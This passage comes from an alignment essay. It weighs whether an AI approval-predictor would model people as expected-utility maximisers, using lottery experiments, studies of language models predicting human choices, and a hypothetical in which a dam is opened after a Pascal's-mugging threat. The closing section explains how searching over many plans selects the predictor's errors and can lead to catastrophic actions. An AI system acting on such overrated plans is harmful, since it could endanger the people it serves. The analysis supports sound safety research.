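| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 85% |

People give small probabilities too much weight and near-certainties too little. The same parameters, fitted in Zurich, reproduce the choices that Kahneman and Tversky had observed decades earlier. An 80% chance of 4,000 gets a weight of only 51%, so the gamble is worth about two-thirds as much as a certain 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 gets a weight of 19% and a 25% chance of 3,000 gets 22%, which are close enough that the gamble with the larger prize is worth more.

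### How much each theory captures

Students gave different answers about the same lottery, so even a perfect theory of the average student would make errors. To allow for this, Fudenberg and colleagues define the completeness of a theory as the share of the achievable improvement that it achieves:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

The naive prediction was that people price a lottery at its average payout. The researchers estimated the lowest possible error by predicting each lottery's price from the average answer that other participants gave for that lottery.

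| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for that lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

The naive prediction already treats people as maximisers who value every dollar equally. The 11% therefore doesn't mean that maximisation explains only 11% of what people do, and it supports Christiano less strongly than it appears to. The table shows that the naive prediction improves a great deal when people are allowed to distort probabilities, but only a little when the utility function is allowed to curve.

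A theory can also fit well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested for this by generating 100 sets of random lottery prices, with two constraints: every price lay between the lottery's two prizes, and a better lottery never got a lower price. A theory's restrictiveness is its error when fitted as closely as possible to these prices, divided by the error from predicting the average payout. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits no better than the average payout scores 1.

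| Theory (25 lotteries with gains only) | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Weighted probabilities, every dollar equal | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, three free numbers | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Prospect theory removed 95% of the error on real answers, but it also removed 71% on random ones, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. The model in the middle row, which distorts probabilities but has no curve in its values, captures nearly everything the full theory does while ruling out many more possible patterns of answers. So in these lotteries people depart from expected value mostly in how they treat probabilities. A maximiser model that takes the stated odds at face value can account for those departures only by adjusting values, which mostly fails.

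Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ruled out a badly chosen formula as the reason expected utility had predicted poorly. They collected people's choices in more than 13,000 gambling problems, a dataset now known as choices13k, and trained neural networks on it under different restrictions. One network could learn any utility function but had to maximise expected utility. Another could also learn any weighting of probabilities, as prospect theory allows. The least restricted network could treat each prize differently depending on everything else on offer. The expected-utility network predicted worst, the prospect-theory network did better, and the least restricted one did best once it had enough data.

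This is good evidence for the moderate form of Christiano's claim. A learner with plenty of data on a kind of choice has strong reason to abandon the maximiser model. But the networks predicted choices in new problems from the same family as their training problems, and Yudkowsky's objection concerns problems outside that family.

### From one group of people to another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how models perform on data they weren't fitted to. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 answers, and the lotteries often differed between papers.

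They compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms that contain no theory of choice. Their expected-utility model had one free number, which sets how cautious people are, and their version of prospect theory had four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries by yes-or-no questions about the prizes and the odds. Kernel regression predicts the price of a lottery from the prices of similar ones.

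When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided each error by the lowest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the test group. A score of 1 means that the method predicted the test group as well as the best method fitted directly to it, and a score of 2 means that its error was twice as large.

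| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 | 2.14 | 4.4 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 | 6.0 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02 | 5.33 | 6.8 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 | 33.2 |

In the best cases, all four methods lost almost no accuracy when applied to a new group, but in the bad cases the algorithms that had predicted best within their original group could be very inaccurate. If a new group of participants resembles a random draw from the same population of groups, its score should fall between the two percentiles at least 81% of the time. The guarantee is weaker than 90% because there were only 44 groups to learn from.

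The result for expected utility is awkward for Christiano because the theory described people worst within a group but had the lowest, and therefore best, score at the 95th percentile when applied to another group. The ranking depends partly on the measure. In plain dollars, the two theories were nearly level, with errors of about $16 at the 95th percentile, compared with more than $31 for each algorithm. A designer or training process that rewards a predictor for reliability in new settings could therefore favour a model of this kind, even though it describes people poorly.

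### Why the flexible algorithms failed

The algorithms had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people, so learning the quirks of particular groups doesn't explain their errors. Andrews and colleagues could check this because 30 of their groups came from a single study across 30 countries, which had used almost exactly the same 27 lotteries everywhere. Among those groups, the four methods' ranges of error were indistinguishable, which means the algorithms coped with new people as well as the theories did.

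The researchers illustrate this with a lottery that pays $10 or nothing on a coin toss, which someone prices at $3. An expected-utility model can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. Both are off by $1 for a second person, who prices the same lottery at $4. But if the lottery instead pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and someone prices it at $11, the expected-utility model predicts a little under $11 while the tree still predicts $3.

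A further test supports the explanation. The researchers used only facts about the lotteries, not people's answers, to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, and their predictions were fairly accurate. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize had varied at all in the training data. The forest's error averaged about five and a half times that of prospect theory in the 129 transfers where the larger prize had not varied, compared with 1.4 times in the rest.

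This is directly relevant to the dam, because the simulator's message gives a new kind of choice to a person the predictor has a lot of data about. The study therefore supports one part of the case for the first premise, that goal-based models carry over well to new situations.

The strength of this support depends on why the theories did better. The tree predicted a price of $3 for a lottery that would pay at least $10. Avoiding that mistake doesn't require a theory of maximisation, only the fact that people don't sell a certain $10 for $3. Some of the theories' advantage may come from elementary facts like this, which are built into their formulas but which the algorithms must learn from data. The comparison did not include a flexible algorithm with only those facts built in. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap, so a predictor trained on very broad data may have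 less need of a compact theory.

How each method fails also matters. A random forest predicts averages of answers it has already seen, so on the night of the message it would predict another ordinary night at the dam. That could be a large error in a study that measures dollars, but it wouldn't drown anyone. An expected-utility model computes with the new numbers, which is why it gets the $11 lottery right and also why it leads to a massacre at the dam.

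### What a language model does with human choices

In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) came close to testing the first premise directly. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the Zurich students' average answers to the 25 lotteries with gains and asked it to write the best program it could for predicting certainty equivalents, using any method. In one version, the model had a single attempt and could not run code. In the other, it worked as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds.

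The researchers repeated this with ten splits of the data, and both versions selected a rank-dependent utility model every time. In these models, a family that includes prospect theory, people maximise a sum of values weighted by distorted probabilities. Both versions were about 99% complete, measured against a flexible prediction system. So an AI given data on human choices, with no restriction on how it represented people, represented them as maximising something.

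There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The instructions described the task as an economic problem about choice under risk, and the students' answers have been public for years, so the language model may have been trained on both the data and the standard theory. Its formula was also not expected utility, since it included the distortions that people show.

The same study shows that the choice was not automatic. The researchers also invented 100 sets of answers that followed common sense about prizes but no particular theory. The single-attempt version used a rank-dependent formula for 92% of them, even though there was no longer any special reason to expect one to be right. The agent, which could check its fit, used one for only 10%. The agent's restrictiveness was 0.025, compared with 0.328 for the single attempt and 0.123 for prospect theory. A system that tests its model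 of people against evidence can apparently give up the economist's formula when the evidence favours another, but at the dam there is no earlier evidence to test the model against.

Telling the agent to select an economic model of risk preferences also raised its use of rank-dependent formulas on the invented answers from 10% to 58%. Completeness on the real answers stayed between 0.985 and 0.994 under every prompt, so a designer who looked only at accuracy on real data could not have told these systems apart.

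In a second experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated shoppers choosing among 24 products. They fitted standard economic models to each product's share of sales, then used them to predict how shoppers would respond to price changes. Mixed logit, which allows for differences between shoppers, predicted shares better than the simplest model, with a restrictiveness of 0.140 against 0.183. But it was worse at predicting how a change in one product's price would affect sales of the others (0.416 against 0.267). A model can therefore get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at predicting how they would respond to a change. The agent did better than both models on both tasks, so greater flexibility did not worsen predictions about price changes in every system.

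### Training on millions of choices

Another approach is to skip theories and train a language model on as much human behaviour as possible. Without such training, language models tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the behaviour of participants who were not in its training data more accurately than the specialised models psychologists had built for that task.

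Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well when a familiar experiment had a new cover story, when a choice between two options became a choice among three, and when logical reasoning problems had no counterpart in its training. These results are better than the random forest's failures would suggest, and they suggest that broad training supplies some of the structure that economists build into their models by hand.

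Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it could repeat strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur still predicted people's choices well in some tasks. If it relies more on patterns in a participant's earlier answers than on the task itself, its success won't extend to a decision that someone faces only once.

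Centaur's training data also did not link a person's choices in one experiment to her choices in another, so the model could not learn how behaviour in one setting relates to behaviour in a different one. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected such data from about 600 people, who each did several of 12 tasks, which included slot-machine games, gambles and divisions of money. The researchers first trained a smaller language model on Psych-101, as their own version of Centaur, and then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from her record in another.

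In this study, a lower score means the model gave more probability to what people actually did. For tasks that involve risk or delay, the new model scored 0.790 when given the same person's record from another task, 0.858 when given someone else's, and 0.889 when given none. So something about how a person chooses carries over from one kind of decision to another, and a model can learn to use it.

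The benefit shrank when the researchers left the task being predicted out of the extra training. The new model beat their version of Centaur on nine of the 12 tasks, but always by less than 3%. On the single-choice gamble, the task closest to the problem at the dam, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.520 against 0.505. Lower is better, and guessing evenly between two one-word answers would score 0.69. Asano and colleagues also note that in one task their model predicted a narrower range of behaviour than people showed. The ability to apply knowledge about a particular person to an unfamiliar kind of decision therefore still looks weak, at least in a model of this size.

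### From lotteries to a valley

All these studies are very different from Yudkowsky's scenario. None of the experiments offered anyone a catastrophic option, and the stakes were small. In the transfer study, prospect theory's typical error was between about $2 and $16 in nine transfers out of ten. A participant who priced a lottery also could not ask who was running it, refuse on principle to take part, or phone someone for advice, which are the things Maria would most likely do.

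The lotteries also leave out the extreme probabilities that the dam example depends on. In the Zurich lotteries with gains, no probability was below 5%. In the earlier example, a maximiser model kept the gates shut if Maria thought the man's threat had a one in 100 million chance of being real. Suppose a predictor instead applied prospect theory, with the numbers that best fitted the Zurich students. Prospect theory would give that chance a weight of about one in 32,000. After its small adjustments to the values, the threat would count for about 16 million units and the valley for about 75,000, so the gates would open.

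The more accurate theory of human gambling is therefore the more dangerous one here, because it exaggerates small chances however small they are. Kahneman and Tversky knew that this part of the theory was unreliable, and wrote in 1979 that people may either overweight a very unlikely event or ignore it altogether, as the real Maria would. Christiano may be right that expected utility maximisation describes people poorly, but a predictor that replaces it with a better formula may still multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake.

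Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise an assumption more basic than the choice of formula, which is that people approximately maximise their preferences, apart from random mistakes. People have limited time and attention, and their errors follow from the shortcuts they take. They may also have no settled way of trading off the values they act on.

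Suppose Maria can't decide between a job abroad and one near her father, and the employer abroad offers another $100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, she would now take the job abroad. But she still can't decide, because she has never put her career and her father on a common scale. Neither a utility function nor prospect theory can represent her indecision, since both must rank one job above the other or make them exactly equal.

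The dam example assumed that Maria has a rate of exchange between lives in the valley and a stranger's simulated victims, and that a predictor might get that rate wrong. She may have no such rate, on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account. They suggest that modellers study how people reason with limited resources, and look for ways to represent values without reducing them to one number. Such a model could more easily represent a person who declines to weigh the two against each other at all. Nobody has yet given one the kind of transfer test that Andrews and colleagues devised, so we don't know whether it would carry over as well as the simple theories do.

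## What do language models assume about people?

A language model learns mostly from what people have written, not from a formula for how they decide. Its training text is full of people explaining their choices, regretting them and criticising other people's. If learning from such text were enough to stop a language model from treating people as expected-utility maximisers, it should predict that people are about as inconsistent as they really are.

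Experiments on this question test different things, and their results are easy to confuse. An approval-directed agent built on a language model would use the model to *predict* Maria's judgment. Some researchers instead tell a model to *simulate* a person by answering as she would, and many record the model's *own choices*. A model that always takes the better bet might still predict correctly that Maria won't, so its own choices are only indirect evidence of how it would predict hers.

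### Predicting gamblers

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models of that year on 9,831 problems from choices13k, the collection of gambles that Peterson and colleagues had used. Each problem describes two "gambling machines", such as one that always pays $5 and one that pays $10 half the time. The researchers asked the models to predict which machine a person would choose, to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each, or to choose for themselves. In one version the model answered at once, and in the other it first reasoned step by step.

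These are the correlations for predicting one person's choice:

| Model | With higher expected value, answering at once | With higher expected value, after reasoning | With real choices, answering at once | With real choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
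| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's immediate predictions followed expected value less closely than people's choices did, but after reasoning it named the machine with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. Its answers to the other two requests also followed expected value closely, with a correlation of 0.85 when it estimated percentages and 0.93 when it chose for itself.

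Reasoning raised the correlation between predictions and real choices for every model that the researchers tested both with and without it. Always predicting the option with the higher expected value would have scored 0.48 on that measure, and GPT-4o scored 0.61, so when it departed from that rule it tended to depart in the same direction as people. But the average squared error rose for three of the four models, probably in part because a model that had reasoned gave a single answer to each problem, even when the real participants were split 60 to 40.

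The instructions said that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally should calculate the expected payoffs, so the results are weaker evidence that models make this assumption by default.

They also stated that participants would get 10% of their prize as a bonus, with any loss counted as zero. Under this rule, the option with the higher expected value doesn't always give the higher expected bonus. A machine that wins or loses $20 on a coin toss has an expected value of zero, but its expected bonus is $1, twice the bonus from a certain $5. If many of the problems were like this, GPT-4o was applying the expected-value formula without working out which option would pay the participant most.

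The results of a smaller test are harder to explain by the wording. When Liu and colleagues described the chooser as a man or a woman in one of three age groups, GPT-4o's reasoned predictions correlated at about 0.97 with expected value for every description. When they described the chooser as a monkey, that correlation fell to 0.87, and the correlation with people's actual choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o could evidently model a less calculating chooser, but it didn't model people that way.

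The immediate answers were wrong in a different way. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers, and expected utility fitted almost exactly as well as prospect theory. The answers reflected people's tendency to care less about each extra dollar, but hardly reflected their tendency to distort the odds, which was the Zurich students' largest departure from expected value. The best-fitting theory was a mixture in which the model usually used the stated odds and sometimes ignored them.

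Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible. Editing removes mistakes and fallacies from articles and books, so a model trained on them gets an overly favourable picture of how people think. They did not test this guess. If it is right, it complicates Christiano's appeal to people's words, because published writing makes writers look more consistent than they are.

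### Working backwards from a choice

The second experiment in the same paper covered the reverse task of inferring a preference from a choice. It reused a 2017 study by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Participants in that study looked at 47 choices that someone else had made between bags of candy, and ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy.

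Someone who takes a bag holding a single black candy over a bag holding four other candies must like black candy a lot. If they had only one bag to choose from, taking it shows nothing about what they like. In a second version, the bags contained electric shocks. There, choosing one shock over four doesn't show a strong preference for that particular shock, since anybody would take one over four.

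The models compared the choices two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons for a full ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for the candies and 0.87 for the shocks. When it answered immediately, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. People's rankings also correlated with those of a model that assumes the chooser is a noisy maximiser, at up to 0.98 for the candies and 0.93 for the shocks. For the shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to that of any rational model, the best of which reached 0.74, so it tended to depart from the theory where people did.

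One question Christiano raised about the objection is whether the fatal prediction looks absurd to us only because we are humans predicting humans. A machine that interpreted conduct in some alien way might not reject the prediction that Maria would drown the valley. GPT-4o's interpretations were nearly the same as people's, at least for candy, which makes it somewhat less likely that a language model would miss an absurdity that any person would notice.

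A person checking a predictor's work could still miss small errors, because people also overestimate how rational others are. Liu and colleagues cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others' choices to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. A human checker might therefore approve a slightly too rational model of Maria for years, and object only when it predicted a massacre. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same 9,831 gambles, so their study can't show whether GPT-4o overestimated human rationality by more than a person would.

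### How newer models bet

These five models are now more than two years old. Most of the later evidence is about the models' own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models took a gamble when they could have had a sure amount instead:

| Model | Gamble has the higher expected value | Gamble has the lower expected value | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
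| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest of these models, took more than half of the bad gambles, while GPT-5.2 took almost none. The newer models showed some caution by taking the sure amount in most of the ties (last column), but a preference that mainly decides ties has little influence on the other choices. The setting also mattered. In the study's "memory" condition, Kimi K2.5 took 26.1% of the bad gambles and only 73.9% of the good ones.

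*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans and with an imaginary agent that always maximises its expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. Leading models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the imaginary agent, while leading models built for conversation had correlations below 0.5. The people's correlation with the agent was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value. Neither group of models was much like the people. The closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

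The difference between the groups seems to come from training in mathematical reasoning. When the researchers compared versions of the same openly available model, the version trained for mathematics consistently came closer to maximising expected payoffs. Training on text alone apparently doesn't make a model a maximiser. This fits the earlier result with GPT-4o, whose predictions followed expected value only when it reasoned first.

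The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, with variations in order, wording and presentation. One variation replaced the odds with a list of past payouts, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing, which is more like what a predictor that learns from a record would have. With this list, the leading reasoning models mostly stayed close to the maximiser, the conversational models moved well away from it, and people moved slightly towards it.

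Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices of both people and language models. On the gambles with stated odds, the curves for people's values and probabilities were almost the same as those for GPT-5.1. The main difference was that people chose the option the formula favoured less reliably, and where losses were involved, they chose almost at random. On that reading, people are maximisers of a kind, but their choices are very noisy. However, a second version of the formula fitted about as well and gave extremely distorted curves for people, which is another example of Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between preference and error.

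Liu and colleagues told their models the chooser's goal. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models with their "thinking" mode switched on choose the option with the highest expected gain even when the instructions set no goal. These models also did better on tests of the consistency conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The most detailed results are for a small model, Qwen3-4B. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more, and it barely distorted probabilities.

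That model behaved very differently when it didn't know the odds. Offered a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance, it strongly preferred the known one. Tak and colleagues report that thinking models avoid unknown odds almost completely, and more strongly than people do.

This matters in the dam case because the man who claims to run the simulation makes a threat but gives no probability. A model that calculates faithfully when a problem states the odds may not do so when it has to come up with them itself. But if it reasons its way to a probability of one in a million, it can do the rest of the calculation as before.

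### The St. Petersburg game

A very old gamble comes closer to the dam than any of these. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. If the prize is $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third, each possible ending contributes exactly $1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so a person who maximised expected dollars would pay any price to play, but real people offer very little. As with Pascal's mugging, nearly all the expected value comes from outcomes that will almost certainly never happen.

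*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tests language models on the game and distinguishes two explanations for a low bid. A model might produce the sort of number that people give, or it might evaluate the risk coherently, in which case its bid should change sensibly when the rules change. The game has been famous for nearly three centuries, and training data contains many accounts of how little people will pay, so a low bid doesn't show that the model would resist an unfamiliar mugging.

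### Questions on which models look more human

Betting is the kind of problem in which calculation is easiest. On other questions, models choose less like calculators.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models from 2023 and 2024 classic questions from psychology experiments. In one pair of questions, most people who are first given $1,000 prefer another $500 for certain to a coin toss for another $1,000. When they are first given $2,000, most prefer a coin toss that might cost them $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. The final amounts are the same in both questions, so a maximiser who cared only about those amounts would make the same choice both times.

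On questions like this about preferences, the more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 matched the human majority on one of six questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. On ten questions about judging evidence, the more advanced models gave more rational answers instead. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to two, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it to all ten.

If predictions of people followed the same pattern, a more capable predictor would give Maria more human values but a less human way of forming beliefs. It would then better predict how much she values a life in the valley, but not her prior, if people dismiss the simulator's message by a shortcut that the predictor doesn't share. It is hard to know whether the trend has lasted, because the models that Bini and colleagues tested came before the training in reasoning that Ge and colleagues link to maximising.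 This may also explain why the two studies point in different directions.

In a more recent study, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium product in about 140,000 trials. They added a line of context before each choice. For instance, a shopper might be buying jam as a treat or replacing a jar that had run out.

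The treat-like contexts roughly doubled the rate at which the average model chose the premium product, as they tend to do with people. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by 36%. The payment method doesn't change the jam, so a maximiser with fixed values for price and quality would not respond to it. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned first were reliably less sensitive to context.

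The models resembled people only partially. According to the theory Sun and colleagues tested, a treat-like context makes people care less about price and more about quality. They could measure this in ten of the models, and both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. In 12%, both changes went in the opposite direction. So the models reached human-looking choices through a different process from the one the theory attributes to people. A predictor could likewise match Maria's choices through a process that differs from hers, so its success in familiar shops would not guarantee success elsewhere.

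### Playing the part of a person

Results about a model's own bets would matter less if the model set its habits aside when asked about somebody else. There is some evidence that models can do this. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other players guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22, and each further step of reasoning lowers it again. Perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational all pick 0.

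Most people guess as if they had taken one or two of these steps. A model that assumed perfectly rational opponents would guess 0 against anyone. The study found that the models treated people as less rational than themselves. This counts against the first premise, because a model that expects people to stop after a step or two isn't treating them as ideal reasoners. It doesn't refute the premise, since someone who reasons only a little way can still be maximising expected utility given what she has worked out.

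The clearest recent sign in the other direction is the hyper-rationality that Park and colleagues found in their simulations of real people. It was far weaker than the lean toward rationality in GPT-4o's predictions of gambles, but it concerned different games, so the two can't be measured on the same scale.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably help it simulate people. *OmniSimulator* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without their thinking mode at simulating users from long histories of their actions. Thinking brought little or no consistent gain, and some models did worse. The written reasoning often consisted of generic justifications or shallow guesses, with no real attempt to reconstruct the user's state of mind.

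Invented reasons can also make predictions worse. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's explanations, such as one participant's doubt that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, to predict whether they intended to buy a product. People's own reasons gave the best predictions, which often got worse when the researchers replaced these reasons with ones made up by a language model.

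This supports Christiano's view of the value of people's words, but only if the words come from the person being predicted. Maria has said and written nothing about men who run the universe, so a predictor would have to invent her reasons.

Simulations also tend to leave out unusual people. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used models without dedicated reasoning in place of human participants in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models reproduced most of the average effects, including several departures from perfect rationality. But the spread of their answers often differed from that of human answers, even for strong models.

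A simulation can be right about the average response and still leave out uncommon ones. That may not matter to a firm that wants to know how a typical manager will respond. It matters more for a system that relies on people to object, because objections to a bad plan may come from a small minority, or be as rare as the warning in Yudkowsky's example.

### When someone could get hurt

Tests with moral stakes are closer to the case of the flooded valley than tests with gambles and jam, and some of them suggest that language models don't assume people maximise expected utility. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others a better overall outcome against a moral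 rule. The researchers asked the models either to answer as people would or to give advice.

The models were more altruistic than the people. In the dilemmas about rules, the models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing, even when acting would have had the better outcome. A maximiser would choose the better outcome whether or not that required acting. If a language model's predictions about Maria had the same bias towards doing nothing, it would predict that she leaves the gates alone.

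Leaning towards inaction can be bad judgment, because inaction can also be the catastrophe, for instance if water is about to come over the top of the dam and only opening the gates will save it. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so they reversed their decision when the researchers reworded it. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether Maria would open the gates, and "no" again when asked whether she would keep them shut. Further tests suggested that these biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. A developer who trained a predictor differently might therefore remove the caution along with the tendency to answer "no".

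The altruism fits a wider pattern. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) gathers studies of language models in games of bargaining, cooperation and coordination, and finds that the models play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people do. Fairer or more cooperative play departs from maximising one's own payoff, while play closer to the equilibrium often comes nearer to it, so models can differ from people in either direction.

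*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts with language models that simulated the players in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated players' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

Two of their findings bear on whether such a model would represent an individual. The simulated players' discussions were shallow and unnaturally harmonious, although disagreement among advisers is one of the main protections against a terrible decision. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference. If a predictor responds so little to such descriptions, Maria's statement that she would never trade lives for anything might not change its prediction of what she does at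 the gates. The models are old, and later ones may respond more to descriptions of a person.

More recent crisis simulations use stronger models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examine how leading models behave in nuclear scenarios, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does the same for geopolitical ones. These papers study the models' own decisions, and a model that escalated in every game might still predict correctly that a human leader would hold back. We can learn how a model predicts people from such simulations only if human players have faced the same crisis and the model has had to forecast their moves.

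One study of risky conduct, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), does include people. Its players choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race to develop AI. The researchers measured how much each feature of the game helped predict a player's next unsafe choice. For people, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the total, and the player's own last move for only 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 came close, with 51% for the opponent's last move, and was the only model for which the features ranked in the same order as for people. The models' policies were more extreme than people's, and people varied more. The models were again playing for themselves rather than predicting people, but the study shows that a 2026 model can respond to the same things as people in a game about danger, though most of those tested did not.

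Training on human writing doesn't rule out the first premise of Yudkowsky's objection. Once they reasoned, several 2024 models predicted people's choices about gambles almost as if people were expected-utility maximisers, even if the instructions encouraged this. This removes one possible reply to the objection, that no system trained on human writing could treat people as maximisers because the writing contains so much evidence that they aren't.

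It would be a much larger step to conclude that such a model would predict that Maria would approve a massacre. GPT-4o's 97% agreement with expected value comes from problems that stated every prize and probability and nothing else a person might care about. In the moral dilemmas, which involved harm to other people, models leaned towards not intervening. None of these experiments found a language model predicting that people would approve a catastrophe.

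## Would a wrong prediction become a wrong action?

Suppose a predictor wrongly concludes that Maria would approve of opening the gates. The valley floods only if the system acts on that prediction. The fifth premise of Yudkowsky's objection is that it would, but that depends on what its designers have built around the predictor.

### Sampling and searching

In a comment under Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey wrote that a system could use a predictor either to sample from the distribution of things a person might do or to search for the action with the highest predicted score. Carey thought Christiano's crater was plausible for sampling, since actions close to the good-enough ones in the human range might well be good too. But a system that searches could still settle on an extreme or unforeseen action that scores best, with catastrophic results.

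Search is riskier because it seeks out the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one plan in a million, and gives it a higher predicted approval than any sound plan could earn. A system that picks one plan at random will choose a bad one about once in a million decisions. A system that compares many plans will choose a bad one whenever the comparison includes one:

| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is a badly overrated plan |
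|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. Maria's dinner program compared only three options, so it was fairly safe from this problem, but Byrnes expected a capable system to evaluate billions or trillions of plans.

Christiano's approval-directed agent and his narrow value learner both look for the highest-ranked option, so Carey's warning applies to them directly. An imitation learner could instead sample from its predictions of what Maria would say.

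Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A system that always takes the action predicted to lead to the most happy people could easily pick an action that only makes people look happy on camera. They prefer to describe a situation to the predictor and sample what comes next. For example, they might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for her results a year later. But they don't consider sampling safe in itself. Designers who know only that a model was trained to predict can't rule out any behaviour in cases unlike its training data, so they also need an account of how it generalises. Yudkowsky's objection is a pessimistic account of this kind.

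### Quantilisers

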